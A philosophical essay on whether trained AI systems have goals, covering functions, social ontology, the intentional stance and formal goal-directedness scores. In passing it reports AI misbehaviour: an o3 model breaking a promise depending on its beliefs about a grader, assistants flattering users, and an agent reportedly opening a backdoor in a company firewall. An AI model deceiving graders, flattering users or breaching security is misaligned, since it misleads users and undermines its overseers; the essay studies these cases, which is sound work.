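Even if training gives a system a goal, it may not determine which goal. Jerry Fodor raised this problem for theories of biological function. Frogs snap at flies, and frogs that did so left more offspring. But suppose that every small, dark, flying thing in the frogs' environment was a fly. Natural selection would then have favoured catching flies and catching small, dark, flying things equally. We therefore cannot tell from which frogs survived whether the snapping is for catching flies or for catching small,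 dark, flying things.

Getting the coin and reaching the end also coincided in the CoinRun agent's training, so its successes give no reason to say that training selected for getting the coin rather than for reaching the end.

One answer is to look at what caused the reward. The program rewarded the agent for touching the coin, and would have done so in the middle of a level if the coin had been there. In that sense, training selected for getting coins, and running right persisted only because it led to them. But this makes the selected function almost the same as the training objective. We would have to call the agent a malfunctioning coin-getter when it ran past the moved coin, which explains its steady running to the right no better than Popa's appeal to the designers' goal does.

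The answer also fails when the reward rule doesn't distinguish between two outcomes. Touching a coin always raised the agent's score, so we could equally say that training selected for coins or for a higher score. Butlin describes actions as outputs that learning has selected because they contribute to greater cumulative reward. He doesn't argue that agents represent reward or would pursue it by any available means, and his condition doesn't require this, though his description might suggest that every such agent has reward as its goal.

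The history of rewards also cannot explain differences between agents that share it. Suppose two networks start from different random weights and both learn to get every coin on the same training levels. After training, one follows the coin when it moves and the other runs to the end of the level. The same rule rewarded both networks for the same successes, so a theory that relies only on what training rewarded implies that they have the same function. If they have different goals, the difference must come from something about the networks themselves.

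### Functions fixed by deployment

A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes an account of function that leaves out training history. It introduces "deployment functions", which depend on what people design, deploy or use a system to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

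The proposal also covers parts that nobody understands. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped it do so. According to the abstract, forming the plates was therefore a function of the minerals. In the same way, a component of a network can have the function of detecting dates if this helps the chatbot answer questions, even if no engineer has identified the component. Unlike a mere causal role, such a function allows for malfunction, because people have decided what the whole system is supposed to do.

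The abstract argues that researchers who study what networks' internal states represent mostly want to explain how well a model does its present job. This is a good reason to use deployment functions to find faults. Deployment functions also help when two outcomes coincide, since the people who deploy a system can usually say which one they want.

Deployment functions are much less useful for identifying goals that nobody wanted. Suppose a company deploys an assistant to give honest advice, and training has made it steer users towards answers that please them. We can call the flattery a failure because whatever produces it does not contribute to the assistant's deployment function, which is to give honest advice. But we can't tell from that function what the assistant is aiming at when it flatters someone, or whether it is aiming at anything. Deployment functions also multiply easily, because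 a swindler who uses the same assistant to write fraudulent letters gives it another one.

### The argument from organisms

A different objection is that neither training nor deployment could give a machine goals of its own, because only living things have them. One version, which draws on Kant, compares a watch with an organism. A watch shows the time because a watchmaker arranged its parts for that purpose, and it has no stake in the result. An organism, by contrast, organises its own matter. Even a single cell has to maintain its membrane, take in energy and repair damage to stay alive, so survival is its own goal, and the watch has no such goal. On this view, language models are like the watch, because whatever they seem to aim at came from outside and they do nothing to keep themselves in existence. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) also starts from the idea that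 agents are autonomous, and classifies these models as something other than agents.

Defenders of the Kantian argument ask whether, when a chatbot gives useless advice about hunting deer, we can tell if it has malfunctioned or is working perfectly and wants to protect the deer. They think the second description makes no sense for current models. But experiments can distinguish an inability from something more like a choice. The late copy of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested was clearly able to finish its task, but whether it would break a promise in order to finish it depended heavily on what it believed about its grader. A defender could reply that this tendency still came from outside the model, because training put it there.

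That reply would also rule out the goals of cells and many human goals, since evolution gave cells their tendency to survive, and parents and teachers give children many of their aims. If the point is instead that a cell would stop being a cell without its goal, few human goals would qualify, since someone who gives up collecting stamps goes on existing. Perhaps the pursuer has to be alive, but not every goal has to serve its survival. But then we need a reason why only a being that maintains itself can have goals unrelated to its maintenance, and the contrast between cells and watches doesn't provide one.

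In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws a similar conclusion from evolution. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which include a deep drive to preserve themselves, from the narrow and temporary "goals" of programs. A moth whose wing markings deceive predators has no idea what it is doing, he accepts, but the deception still serves an interest because its success affects how common the moth's genes become. A deployed language model has no such interest, since deceiving a particular user has no effect on its future copies. Boudry therefore thinks that these models only appear to deceive. He adds that they do nothing until someone prompts them.

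Boudry is right that training on a task does not by itself create a drive for self-preservation, and people who assume that any capable AI will want to survive need a separate argument. But a neutered dog that steals a sausage is trying to get the sausage, even though it can't reproduce. Boudry could reply that the dog's ancestors went through natural selection. Training also kept or changed a model's weights according to their effects, although the weights did not reproduce or compete to survive. He would need to show that only a history of reproduction can produce a goal, and the difference between genes and weights doesn't show that.

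Boudry also writes that current systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. This is hard to reconcile with Brown and Young's maze agents, which consistently preferred some objects to others, though nobody had chosen those preferences for them. *Goals Without Authors*, by the AI safety organisation LawZero, gives a more worrying example, in which researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that one of their AI agents had connected to an outside address and effectively opened a backdoor in the company's firewall. LawZero uses the term "implicit agency" for the tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own. Because the term describes only how models act, Boudry could still reply that the agent had no interest in the outcome. He could be right, but the company would still need to know what the agent was likely to do next.

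Two groups have responded more directly to Boudry's side of the debate. He reports that the people who wrote an article on "evolvable AI" told him that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may use it to gain leverage over people. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, answered a similar criticism from Séb Krier of Google by saying that developers talk about the motivations of AI systems because it is useful and predictive. Neither answer shows that a model has interests in Boudry's sense. The AI Futures Project doesn't need to show this, because it assumes that a description of a system's drives can be correct even if the system has nothing at stake.

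Boudry thinks natural selection could produce AI systems with drives of their own if programs copied themselves and competed outside human control for long enough. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

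## Social kinds, and goals that nobody set

Societies, like evolution, can produce things that nobody designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) quotes Adam Ferguson, who wrote in 1767 that nations stumble on establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Learned goals could be like this, since people run the training but often nobody chooses what the system ends up pursuing. Philosophers disagree about how such products depend on people, and in particular about which of them exist only because people accept that they exist.

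### How acceptance makes money

In John Searle's account of money, a banknote can be used to pay for lunch only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A screwdriver, by contrast, turns screws because of its shape, whatever anyone thinks of it. Searle calls functions that depend on this kind of acceptance "status functions". People impose them by accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in C". For example, paper issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). The status brings rights and duties, such as the right to settle a debt with banknotes.

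A note can be money without anyone having accepted it individually. In Searle's example, a ten-dollar bill falls straight from the printing press into a crack in the floor, and it is still a ten-dollar bill although nobody has ever thought about it. Searle calls money "ontologically subjective", meaning that it exists only because people have certain attitudes. But claims about it can be "epistemically objective", meaning that they aren't a matter of opinion, so someone who takes a ten-dollar bill for a twenty is wrong.

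Even money depends on more than people's acceptance of it. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, points out that people in a warm country could hardly use ice as money, and nobody could use rocks the size of the moon. He agrees with Francesco Guala that what counts as money depends partly on the causal properties of the things that serve as money. Searle admits such constraints but considers them almost trivial.

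### Recessions, wars and permanent residents

Thomasson objected that many social kinds don't fit Searle's account. An economy can be in recession even if nobody thinks so or knows what a recession is. Searle later accepted this, but described recessions as "systematic fallouts" of facts that do require acceptance, such as facts about money. Khalidi replies that this may be true of recessions, but that Searle hasn't shown that it is true of every such kind.

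Khalidi sorts social kinds by asking whether the kind could exist if nobody had any attitudes towards it, and whether a particular instance could.

| Does the kind require attitudes towards it? | Does each instance require them? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | recession, racism |
| Yes | No | money, war |
| Yes | Yes | permanent resident, prime minister |

Racism requires people to have attitudes towards other people, but not to have the concept of racism, and racists may sincerely deny that they are racist. People conduct wars according to rules, however, and it is hard to see how they could have such rules without some concept of war. But a particular border skirmish could drag on and escalate into a war without either country declaring one or anybody calling it a war at the time. A historian could later correctly conclude from the troop numbers and casualties that it had been a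 war. Permanent residency requires more, since nobody becomes a permanent resident until an official decides that they have met the conditions.

Searle would disagree about the skirmish. He imagines a cocktail party for everyone in Paris that gets out of hand and kills more people than the Battle of Austerlitz. In his view it is still not a war, because an event is a war only if people think it is one. Khalidi answers that a bystander or a judge could correctly conclude that the party had turned into a brawl, even if all the guests insisted it was a party. This seems right. If everyone can be wrong about whether an event is a party, general agreement probably isn't enough to settle what a machine is aiming at.

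Khalidi also explains why some social kinds are more worth investigating than others. Suppose a legislature required permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater. All permanent residents would then be good underwater swimmers, but the connection wouldn't be worth studying, because the legislature wrote it into the rules. By contrast, the features of a recession, such as falling trade and rising unemployment, go together because some of them cause others. Haslanger (2020), in *What Is Race?*, compares the discovery of social kinds to that of chemical kinds. Her example is the "urban pioneer", the artist or bohemian who moves to a poor neighbourhood for the low rent. Cafés follow, landlords raise the rents, and the earlier residents have to leave, but the pioneers don't need to know that they are playing a part in this.

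### Who sets the conditions, and what the conditions mention

We can ask what makes a piece of paper a dollar bill, and the answer is that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it. We can also ask why being issued by the Bureau makes something a dollar bill. Searle's answer is that people accept a rule to that effect. *Social Ontology* (Epstein 2025) calls whatever answers this second question the kind's anchors. The difference between the questions is like the difference between what a word means and what gives it that meaning. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer, deny that anchoring is a distinct relation. Epstein has argued elsewhere that it is, but says that keeping the two questions apart is helpful either way.

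People's intentions can help set the conditions for being a certain kind of artifact, and the conditions themselves can mention intentions. Epstein (2012), in *Review of Creations of the Mind*, uses this distinction to separate four positions. Thomasson gives intentions both roles, since makers' concepts settle what a chair is, and part of being a chair is that someone intended the object to be one. Crawford Elder gives them neither role, because on his view histories of copying determine what an artifact is. On the third position, people set the conditions, but the conditions mention only what the object does, which Epstein suggests may be true of watches and trucks. On the fourth, the conditions mention intentions, but nobody's concepts set those conditions, which might be true of dances.

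The third position is a real possibility for goals. Researchers could decide that "goal" requires only a certain pattern of behaviour. People would then have set the conditions for having a goal, but whether a system met them would not depend on what anyone intended or accepted.

Where a kind does depend on attitudes, they needn't be the maker's. Juvshik argues in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts* that an artifact can depend on its maker's intention, on a group's acceptance, or, often, on both. Georgia O'Keeffe thought some of her early paintings were failures and tried to destroy them, but museums later exhibited them as successful paintings. A child who forgets the eggs may decide she has failed to make pancakes, while her parents eat the result and call it pancakes. Juvshik also uses Marcel Scheele's example of the figure-eight, a metal device that manufacturers designed for descending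 a rope. Climbers began using it to protect their partners as well. Some of them thought this was too risky, and most ignored the debate. In Scheele's view, the climbing community's acceptance made it a device for both uses.

### The argument from intentional practices

Someone who is impressed by examples like spoons and banknotes might argue that there is something wrong with the whole idea of a learned goal:

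1. Terms for things that people make or sustain get checkable application conditions only from intentional practices, which are activities that people carry out deliberately, guided by a concept of what they are making or maintaining.
2. Training is not clearly an intentional practice of making learned goals.
3. So "goal", said of a learned goal, has no checkable application conditions.

The conclusion is too strong even if we accept both premises. If it is merely unclear whether training is the right kind of practice, then at most it is unclear whether the term has checkable conditions. The premises do have some appeal. Potters can tell a cup from a failed attempt at one because they know what a cup is supposed to be like. If nobody was trying to make a certain thing, there can seem to be no standard for saying whether anyone has made it. The second premise looks plausible when we think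 of an algorithm adjusting millions of weights to raise a score.

Recessions are a problem for the first premise. Suppose historians agree to call two consecutive quarters of falling output a recession, and find good records from an old trading city whose inhabitants had no such concept. The historians could check the records against their definition and find that the city was in recession in a particular year. Its inhabitants bought, sold and hired deliberately, but none of them was trying to cause or maintain a recession.

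A defender of the argument could reply that these conditions do come from an intentional practice, that of the historians who defined the word. Epstein's distinction shows why this doesn't help. The first premise would now be about the practice of using a term, while the second is about the practice of making the thing. Whether engineers intend to make goals has no direct bearing on whether researchers have given the word "goal" a definite use. To repair the argument, the defender would have to show that researchers' use of the word is too confused to supply any conditions.

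Footpaths create a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artifacts notes that people who keep taking the same straight line from the kitchen to the vegetable garden can wear a path without meaning to. Anyone can see the path in the grass. The defender might say that walking is an intentional practice, but engineers also train networks intentionally. If a deliberate activity can supply conditions for its unplanned results, then training can do the same for learned goals, and the second premise no longer supports the argument. If the activity has to be guided by a concept of the result, then walking doesn't qualify, and the footpath is a counterexample to the first premise.

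The encyclopedia also asks why a path worn deliberately should count as an artifact but an identical path worn by accident should not. Perhaps there is no good reason. But both are paths whether or not we call them artifacts, and we can tell that without knowing what the walkers intended.

Domesticated plants and animals are more like learned goals, because they come from a long process in which some variants survived and others didn't. In an interview with Eat This Podcast (2025), Robert Spengler, who wrote *Nature's Greatest Success*, distinguishes cultivation, the set of behaviours by which people maintain populations of plants or animals, from domestication, an evolutionary process that often, but not always, results from it. He thinks the phrase "they domesticated this" misleads people into thinking domestication was intentional. If he is right, early farmers deliberately looked after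 their crops without aiming at many of the traits that now identify them as domesticated. Botanists can still check for those traits. For example, ripe ears of domesticated wheat keep their grains, while those of wild wheat shatter.

Sperber (2007), in *Seedless Grapes*, argues that domesticated species have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at the same time. A seedless grape can't grow into a new vine, but it still has a biological function, because it attracts people, who eat it and propagate the vine. Being good to eat is both what people want from the grape and how the vine reproduces. Sperber concludes that social scientists can't usefully define "artifact", because there is no sharp line between the products of nature and those of culture. This also makes it hard to say which terms the first premise covers, because farmers sustain the vine, but the vine also sustains itself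 by appealing to them.

The premise also has a problem with its scope. People apply "goal" to one another and to animals, so the conditions for having one may come from those uses. Whether those conditions carry over to a network doesn't depend on how deliberate the training was.

A more modest version of the argument is worth keeping. When people make something on purpose, their concept of it usually provides a standard; otherwise, the standard has to come from somewhere else. Economists have statistics on output and employment, and walkers can look at the grass. Researchers who study trained systems have experiments, such as moving the coin in CoinRun, but no agreed rule for which results are enough to say that a system has a goal. That is a good reason to work on a rule, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

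### Training a character on purpose

The second premise is most convincing for preferences that nobody expected, such as the tendency of Langosco and colleagues' maze agent to choose colour over shape. It is least convincing for deliberate character training, in which developers describe the character they want a model to have and then train the model to fit the description. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution in this way. Højmark and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they trained models to please a grader, a company's leadership or users. Both are clearly intentional practices, because people guided the work with a concept of what they were trying to produce.

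The defender might say that these developers were only trying to produce behaviour. This is plausible for a company that rewards polite answers because customers like them. It is less plausible for Anthropic, which has stated intentions about Claude's values, or for an experiment designed to make models with different motives. The defender might also say that character training is unreliable. But a potter whose cups often crack in the kiln is still trying to make cups, and developers can likewise be trying to shape a model's character even if they often fail.

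One well-established practice of this kind would undermine the argument even for unplanned goals. Once people have a practice of making war, a conflict can be a war even if nobody calls it one. Similarly, if character training gives "goal" checkable conditions, a preference that nobody planned might meet them too. The defender could reject this step by claiming that each goal, like each case of permanent residence, requires somebody to have intended or recognised it.

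That claim has the awkward consequence that if one company deliberately trained a model to seek its users' approval, and another got the same weights by accident, only the first model would have that goal. As with theories that rely on training history, this difference would not help anyone predict what either model will do.

Developers can also adopt a tendency they first produced by accident, such as a model's habit of admitting its mistakes without being asked. Even before the developers adopt it, someone could presumably check whether the model has the tendency.

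### A word without conditions and a system without goals

Even if the argument from intentional practices succeeded, it would not show that trained systems have no goals, because its conclusion is about the word "goal". We can say there were no witches because "witch" had application conditions and no woman met them. If "goal" had no such conditions when people applied it to learned goals, there would be nothing for the CoinRun agent to fail to meet. "The agent has no goal" would then be as empty as "the agent has a goal", and a sceptic could not assert it.

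Calling the conditions for having a goal "checkable" could mean that they are testable, statable or settled. If they are settled but not testable, the agent may have a goal that nobody can detect. If they are not statable, the agent may still meet them. Only unsettled conditions would leave no fact about whether the agent has a goal, and then the sceptic couldn't appeal to such a fact either.

People can be affected by something they have no word for, as the inhabitants of the trading city could be when the recession took their livelihoods. *Kinds Before Their Concepts* (2026) examines how historians can explain the emergence of social kinds before anyone recognised them, focusing on race. Researchers with a better concept of a goal might likewise discover that a system they studied years earlier had a goal, or that it didn't and people had been misled by the way it talked.

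### Whether attributing a goal can create it

If acceptance can turn paper into money, perhaps it can also turn a tendency into a goal. Suppose, in Searle's terms, that the AI industry came to accept that a system for which the provider has registered a goal (X) counts as having that goal (Y) under the industry's rules (C). Registration might bring duties, such as compensating customers when the system does something else. The "intended purpose" in EU law already works a little like this, since it depends on what the provider states in certain documents.

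Registered goals would be real in the way that permanent residence is real, and inspectors could check them by reading the register. Thomasson argues that a community can't be wrong about the conditions it collectively accepts as sufficient for something to be money, because its acceptance makes them sufficient. The same would hold for the industry and its rule. But the industry could still be wrong about some conditions it believes are necessary. A clerk could also misread the register, and foreigners would have to learn the rule by investigation, as they would have to learn what another society uses as money.

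But Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to find out something that the agent's behaviour could show and an announcement could not. If acceptance settled what the agent's goal was, nobody would need to look at the system, and their experiment would have been as pointless as weighing a banknote to find out how much it is worth. Researchers who run such experiments, and are prepared for either result, are treating goals as something to discover.

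A banknote works as money because people accept it. A shopkeeper takes it because she expects other people to take it from her. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, would run to the right whether or not anyone accepted that it was trying to reach the end of the level. Juvshik discusses a case, from Beth Preston, in which people accepted that an object had a function it couldn't perform. In the seventeenth century, people made beaked masks to protect the wearer from the plague. The masks didn't work, but people believed that they did and went on making them. On Juvshik's account, acceptance can explain why they were plague masks, even though it couldn't make them protect anyone. Similarly, a register could make "gives honest advice" the official goal of a model that flatters its users.

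The philosopher Ásta holds that some social properties belong to things because people confer them. She gives the example of a baseball umpire, who makes a pitch a strike by calling it one. Television viewers can accept that the call stands and still argue about where the ball went. A registered goal would be like the umpire's call. It could matter a great deal for contracts and liability, but people worried about what a system will do need to know facts about the system that don't depend on what was registered.

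It is also doubtful that agreement is enough to create even an ordinary social kind. Epstein tests a deliberately simple theory on which a community creates property by unanimously agreeing to a document about who owns which land. If everyone signs the document but then forgets about it and never acts on it, it isn't clear that anybody owns anything, even though they all once agreed on who owned what. Similarly, if everyone described a model as wanting to help them, but this made no difference to how they used it, trained it or held anyone responsible for it, they would have created even less than a registered goal.

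Attributing a goal to a system could also help cause the system to have that goal. Sally Haslanger distinguishes social factors that cause something to exist, or to be as it is, from social factors that form part of its definition. Ian Hacking describes how causes of the first kind can form loops. When officials classify people as refugees, others treat those people differently, the people change in response, and these changes affect how officials later apply the classification. An AI company could start a similar loop. If its engineers became convinced that a model wanted approval, they might change the training in ways that made the next model seek approval more, or less.

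Language models offer another route because they learn from text, some of which is about AI systems. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, invented documents about a grader changed how often a model broke its promise, which shows that texts can have large effects of this general kind. However, those documents described what the grader wanted, not what the model wanted, and the researchers used them in a concentrated dose. The result makes it credible that stories about what AI systems want could influence what later systems do, but it doesn't show that a model comes to have whatever goal people ascribe to it.

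Even if attributions work in this way, people can be wrong about their effects. Articles claiming that AI systems crave power might make a later model more inclined to seek power, make it avoid the subject, or have no effect, and their writers would have no special knowledge of which had happened. Similarly, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can bring the bank down by prompting customers to withdraw their money, but the people who spread the rumour have to look at the bank's accounts, like everyone else, to find out whether it did.

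Learned goals are therefore more like recessions than money, since nobody has to set them or believe in them. But a recession consists partly of what people are doing, so there can't be one without people. The CoinRun agent would keep running to the right on an unattended computer, even if everyone who had trained it was dead. Khalidi points out that many real things exist because of human minds, including polyethylene, which chemists synthesise in laboratories. People had to make it, but it would remain polyethylene without them. If the way the agent behaves is enough for it to have a goal, the goal likewise depends on people only for its creation, and it isn't a social kind.

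## Goals attributed because they predict behaviour

The CoinRun agent would keep running to the right on an unattended computer, but a marble will also roll to the bottom of a bowl with nobody watching, and few people would say the marble is trying to get there. If behaviour can be enough for having a goal, we need to know what kind of behaviour. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict what it does, regardless of whether anyone intended the goal or how the system came to exist.

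### The intentional stance

Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from its code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then ask what a sensible player would do. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

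Interpretationism turns this method into a condition for having a goal. As Lederman and Mahowald state it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Here, a good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. Attributing a desire for coffee to a person lets us predict that she will go to the café, stop after a few cups and perhaps want more tomorrow, whereas attributing a "desire" to fall to an apple lets us predict only that it will fall.

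People can be wrong about which explanation of a system's behaviour is best. Someone who chats for an hour with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might conclude that it has beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a description of ELIZA's simple workings predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes, so on the interpretationist view it has neither.

They think interpretationists have a good case for attributing such states to modern language models. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it replies that Lu holds office hours and reads French. These answers would be very hard to derive from the weights but easy to derive from the assumption that the model believes what we told it. The assumption can hold even if the model invents some details. If it makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will put Lu's office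 in Cambridge. If its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would say that it had no beliefs.

How easy a prediction is to derive depends on who is deriving it. A being that could instantly compute every output of a network would not need to attribute goals to the network to predict its behaviour, so a network's goals may seem to depend on our limitations. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, answers that having a goal in this sense consists in objective patterns of behaviour, which we can recognise by taking the intentional stance. Even a being with unlimited computing power could notice such a pattern, for example that many different sequences of chess moves end in the capture of a queen.

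A machine that only looks up stored answers is a more difficult case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a version of an example by the philosopher Ned Block, in which an enormous table stores a language model's outputs for an exhaustive set of inputs. If attributing a goal to the model predicts its outputs, it predicts the table's outputs equally well. An interpretationist has to either accept that the table has the goal or add a condition about what happens inside the system. The reply about ELIZA doesn't help here, because the table would make only the mistakes the model made. Nobody could build such a table for every conversation people might have with a chatbot, so the example doesn't matter to researchers who only want to predict real systems. But it is a reason to doubt that predictive success is all there is to having a goal.

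The CoinRun agent meets the interpretationist standard fairly well. If we assume it aims to get to the right, we can predict that it will jump over a pit and dodge an enemy on a level it has never seen. But it might just have a set of habits, such as jumping when an obstacle is close. Researchers could compare the two explanations by building levels where the agent has to make a long detour to the left before it can get to the right. If it took the detour, such habits would be a poor explanation. If it kept jumping against the obstacle forever, they would be the better explanation, although the agent might still have the goal and be bad at finding routes.

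### Agents, devices and reversed controls

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg turned the intentional stance into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compare two sorts of hypothesis about an observed system. It may be a device, which is a program that turns inputs into outputs, or an agent, which usually takes the best action for some goal and sometimes acts at random. Simpler goals start with a higher probability, and Bayes's theorem then gives the probability of each hypothesis after the observations. For example, suppose we initially consider an agent and a device equally likely, and an agent would have taken the observed path with probability 8% and a device with probability 2%. The probability that the system is an agent is then 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%.

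In a small maze, their method classified movement along walls or in circles as the behaviour of a device, and movement towards a target as that of an agent, even if the target changed. But their model of an agent is crude because it treats mistakes as random, and real agents' mistakes aren't. A mediocre chess player is clearly trying to win, but she may fall for the same trap every time.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed a different test. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. Suppose a moving floor carries a mouse right whenever it steps left. If the mouse is after the cheese on the left, it should learn to step right, whereas a clockwork mouse would keep stepping left.

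This definition is hard to apply to trained networks with fixed weights. If someone reversed the controls in CoinRun after training, the agent would probably run into the left-hand wall and stay there. If someone had reversed them before training, training would have produced an agent that pressed the other button. So the network on its own seems not to meet the definition, while the network together with its training procedure does.

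The answer can also depend on how a researcher draws the causal diagram. The method of Kenton and colleagues requires the researcher to label some variables as "mechanisms", which determine how other variables behave. According to later work by two of the same researchers and others, the method finds an agent in a simple mouse example only if the diagram includes these variables, even though the diagrams with and without them describe essentially the same situation.

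### Scoring a mouse

That later work, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score that measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Suppose a mouse stands between two paths and can see which one leads to cheese. It takes the path to the cheese 90% of the time. We want to know how strongly this behaviour suggests that the mouse has the goal of getting cheese. We represent that goal by a utility function U, which equals +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

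Mice can pursue cheese with more or less skill, so MacDermott and colleagues consider a whole family of policies. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, in order to assume as little as possible about the mouse. In this example, these are the "softmax" policies:

$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

Here π(a) is the probability of taking path a, and β determines how strongly the utility affects the choice. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. If β is large, it nearly always goes to the cheese, and if β is negative, it tends to avoid the cheese.

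The score is the average advantage of the best-fitting policy over a uniform guess among the n options:

$$\text{score} = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

E is the average over the mouse's actual choices. The best fit is β = ln 3, or about 1.10, because the policy then takes the path to the cheese 90% of the time, as the mouse does. The policy's average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, which is −0.325. A uniform guess gets ln 0.5, or −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

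| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last two rows may be surprising, because a mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time gets the same score as one that seeks it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are due to chance. They point out that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. Safety researchers would need to make this change, or at least check the sign of β, because otherwise a system that reliably prevents accidents could get the same score as one that reliably causes them.

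Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because half the original β then fits equally well. When a task involves several decisions, the score is the sum of the advantages from each decision. Ten choices like the mouse's could give a score of up to 6.9, so comparing raw scores from tasks of different lengths makes little sense.

### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 for the goal of maximising the reward when the target was a single square, but 16.8 when the target extended for three squares along the top and side of the grid. A larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

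They also had a program search for the goal that best predicted each policy. With these goals, the scores stayed between 32 and 36 regardless of the target's size. The policies headed for the nearest part of the target, so a goal that included only the nearest squares predicted their behaviour better than the actual reward did. A policy can therefore be optimal for one reward even though a different goal better predicts its behaviour.

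Suppose a mouse can affect tomorrow's supply of cheese only through its choice of where to sleep tonight. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, some goal about sleeping places predicts the mouse's choices at least as well as any goal about tomorrow's cheese. Researchers therefore don't have to follow the consequences of an action indefinitely to find evidence of a goal, but they also can't use the score to distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else.

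The score depends heavily on the choice of target. If the target is the system's own output, every deterministic system can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Even the machine that always prints "q" would count as perfectly goal-directed. For the same reason, scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. If researchers overlook what a system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as evidence, and a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than a sign that there is none.

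The measure's results also depend on the situations in which researchers test the system. On CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end always coincide, so a utility function for one gets the same score as a utility function for the other. The measure would therefore distinguish the two goals no better than watching the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments which change the environment might help separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this for future work.

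### No cheese, a stone, a black hole and two mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises this measure using four variations on the mouse example. In the first, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as the best possible search.

MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in this maze, so all behaviour there is equally directed at cheese. This isn't a serious problem if the score measures evidence of a goal, since a maze without cheese offers little evidence either way. But a hungry mouse still wants cheese when someone empties the maze, so it would be a problem if the score were a condition for having a goal. An interpretationist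 should therefore say that whether the mouse has the goal also depends on what it would do in other mazes.

In the second example, a stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so its behaviour is the same whether or not it is doing its best to reach the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the proof may already cover this case. The stone has only one option, so we can predict its behaviour perfectly without assuming any goal, and its score is zero.

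In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on what we mean by affecting the utility, because the mouse's moves lead to different states with the same utility. But the formula gives zero under either meaning, because when both moves have the same utility, every softmax policy chooses between them uniformly at random. The score can be positive only if we change the goal, for example by assuming that the mouse prefers to reach the black hole sooner. The score therefore depends on the choice of target, a limitation that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge.

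The fourth example is the hardest. Two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the definition doesn't allow. If the mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such situations, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

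One way to break the loop is to assume that each mouse sees only the other's previous move. Another is to hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the first mouse's environment. Researchers can often do this with AI systems, because they can run the same copy of the second system repeatedly. But the score would then apply only to the first system's behaviour with that partner. If both systems keep adapting to each other, there may be no stable policy to score. This limitation matters because many AI agents now work with other agents and with people.

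Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. They are right about what the score shows, but their conclusion is too strong. Once researchers have specified a target, a set of actions and an environment, how well the goal predicts the system's behaviour is an objective fact, just as the distance to a town is objective once we have chosen where to measure from. Researchers still have to justify the specification, and a system that scores low for one target may score high for another.

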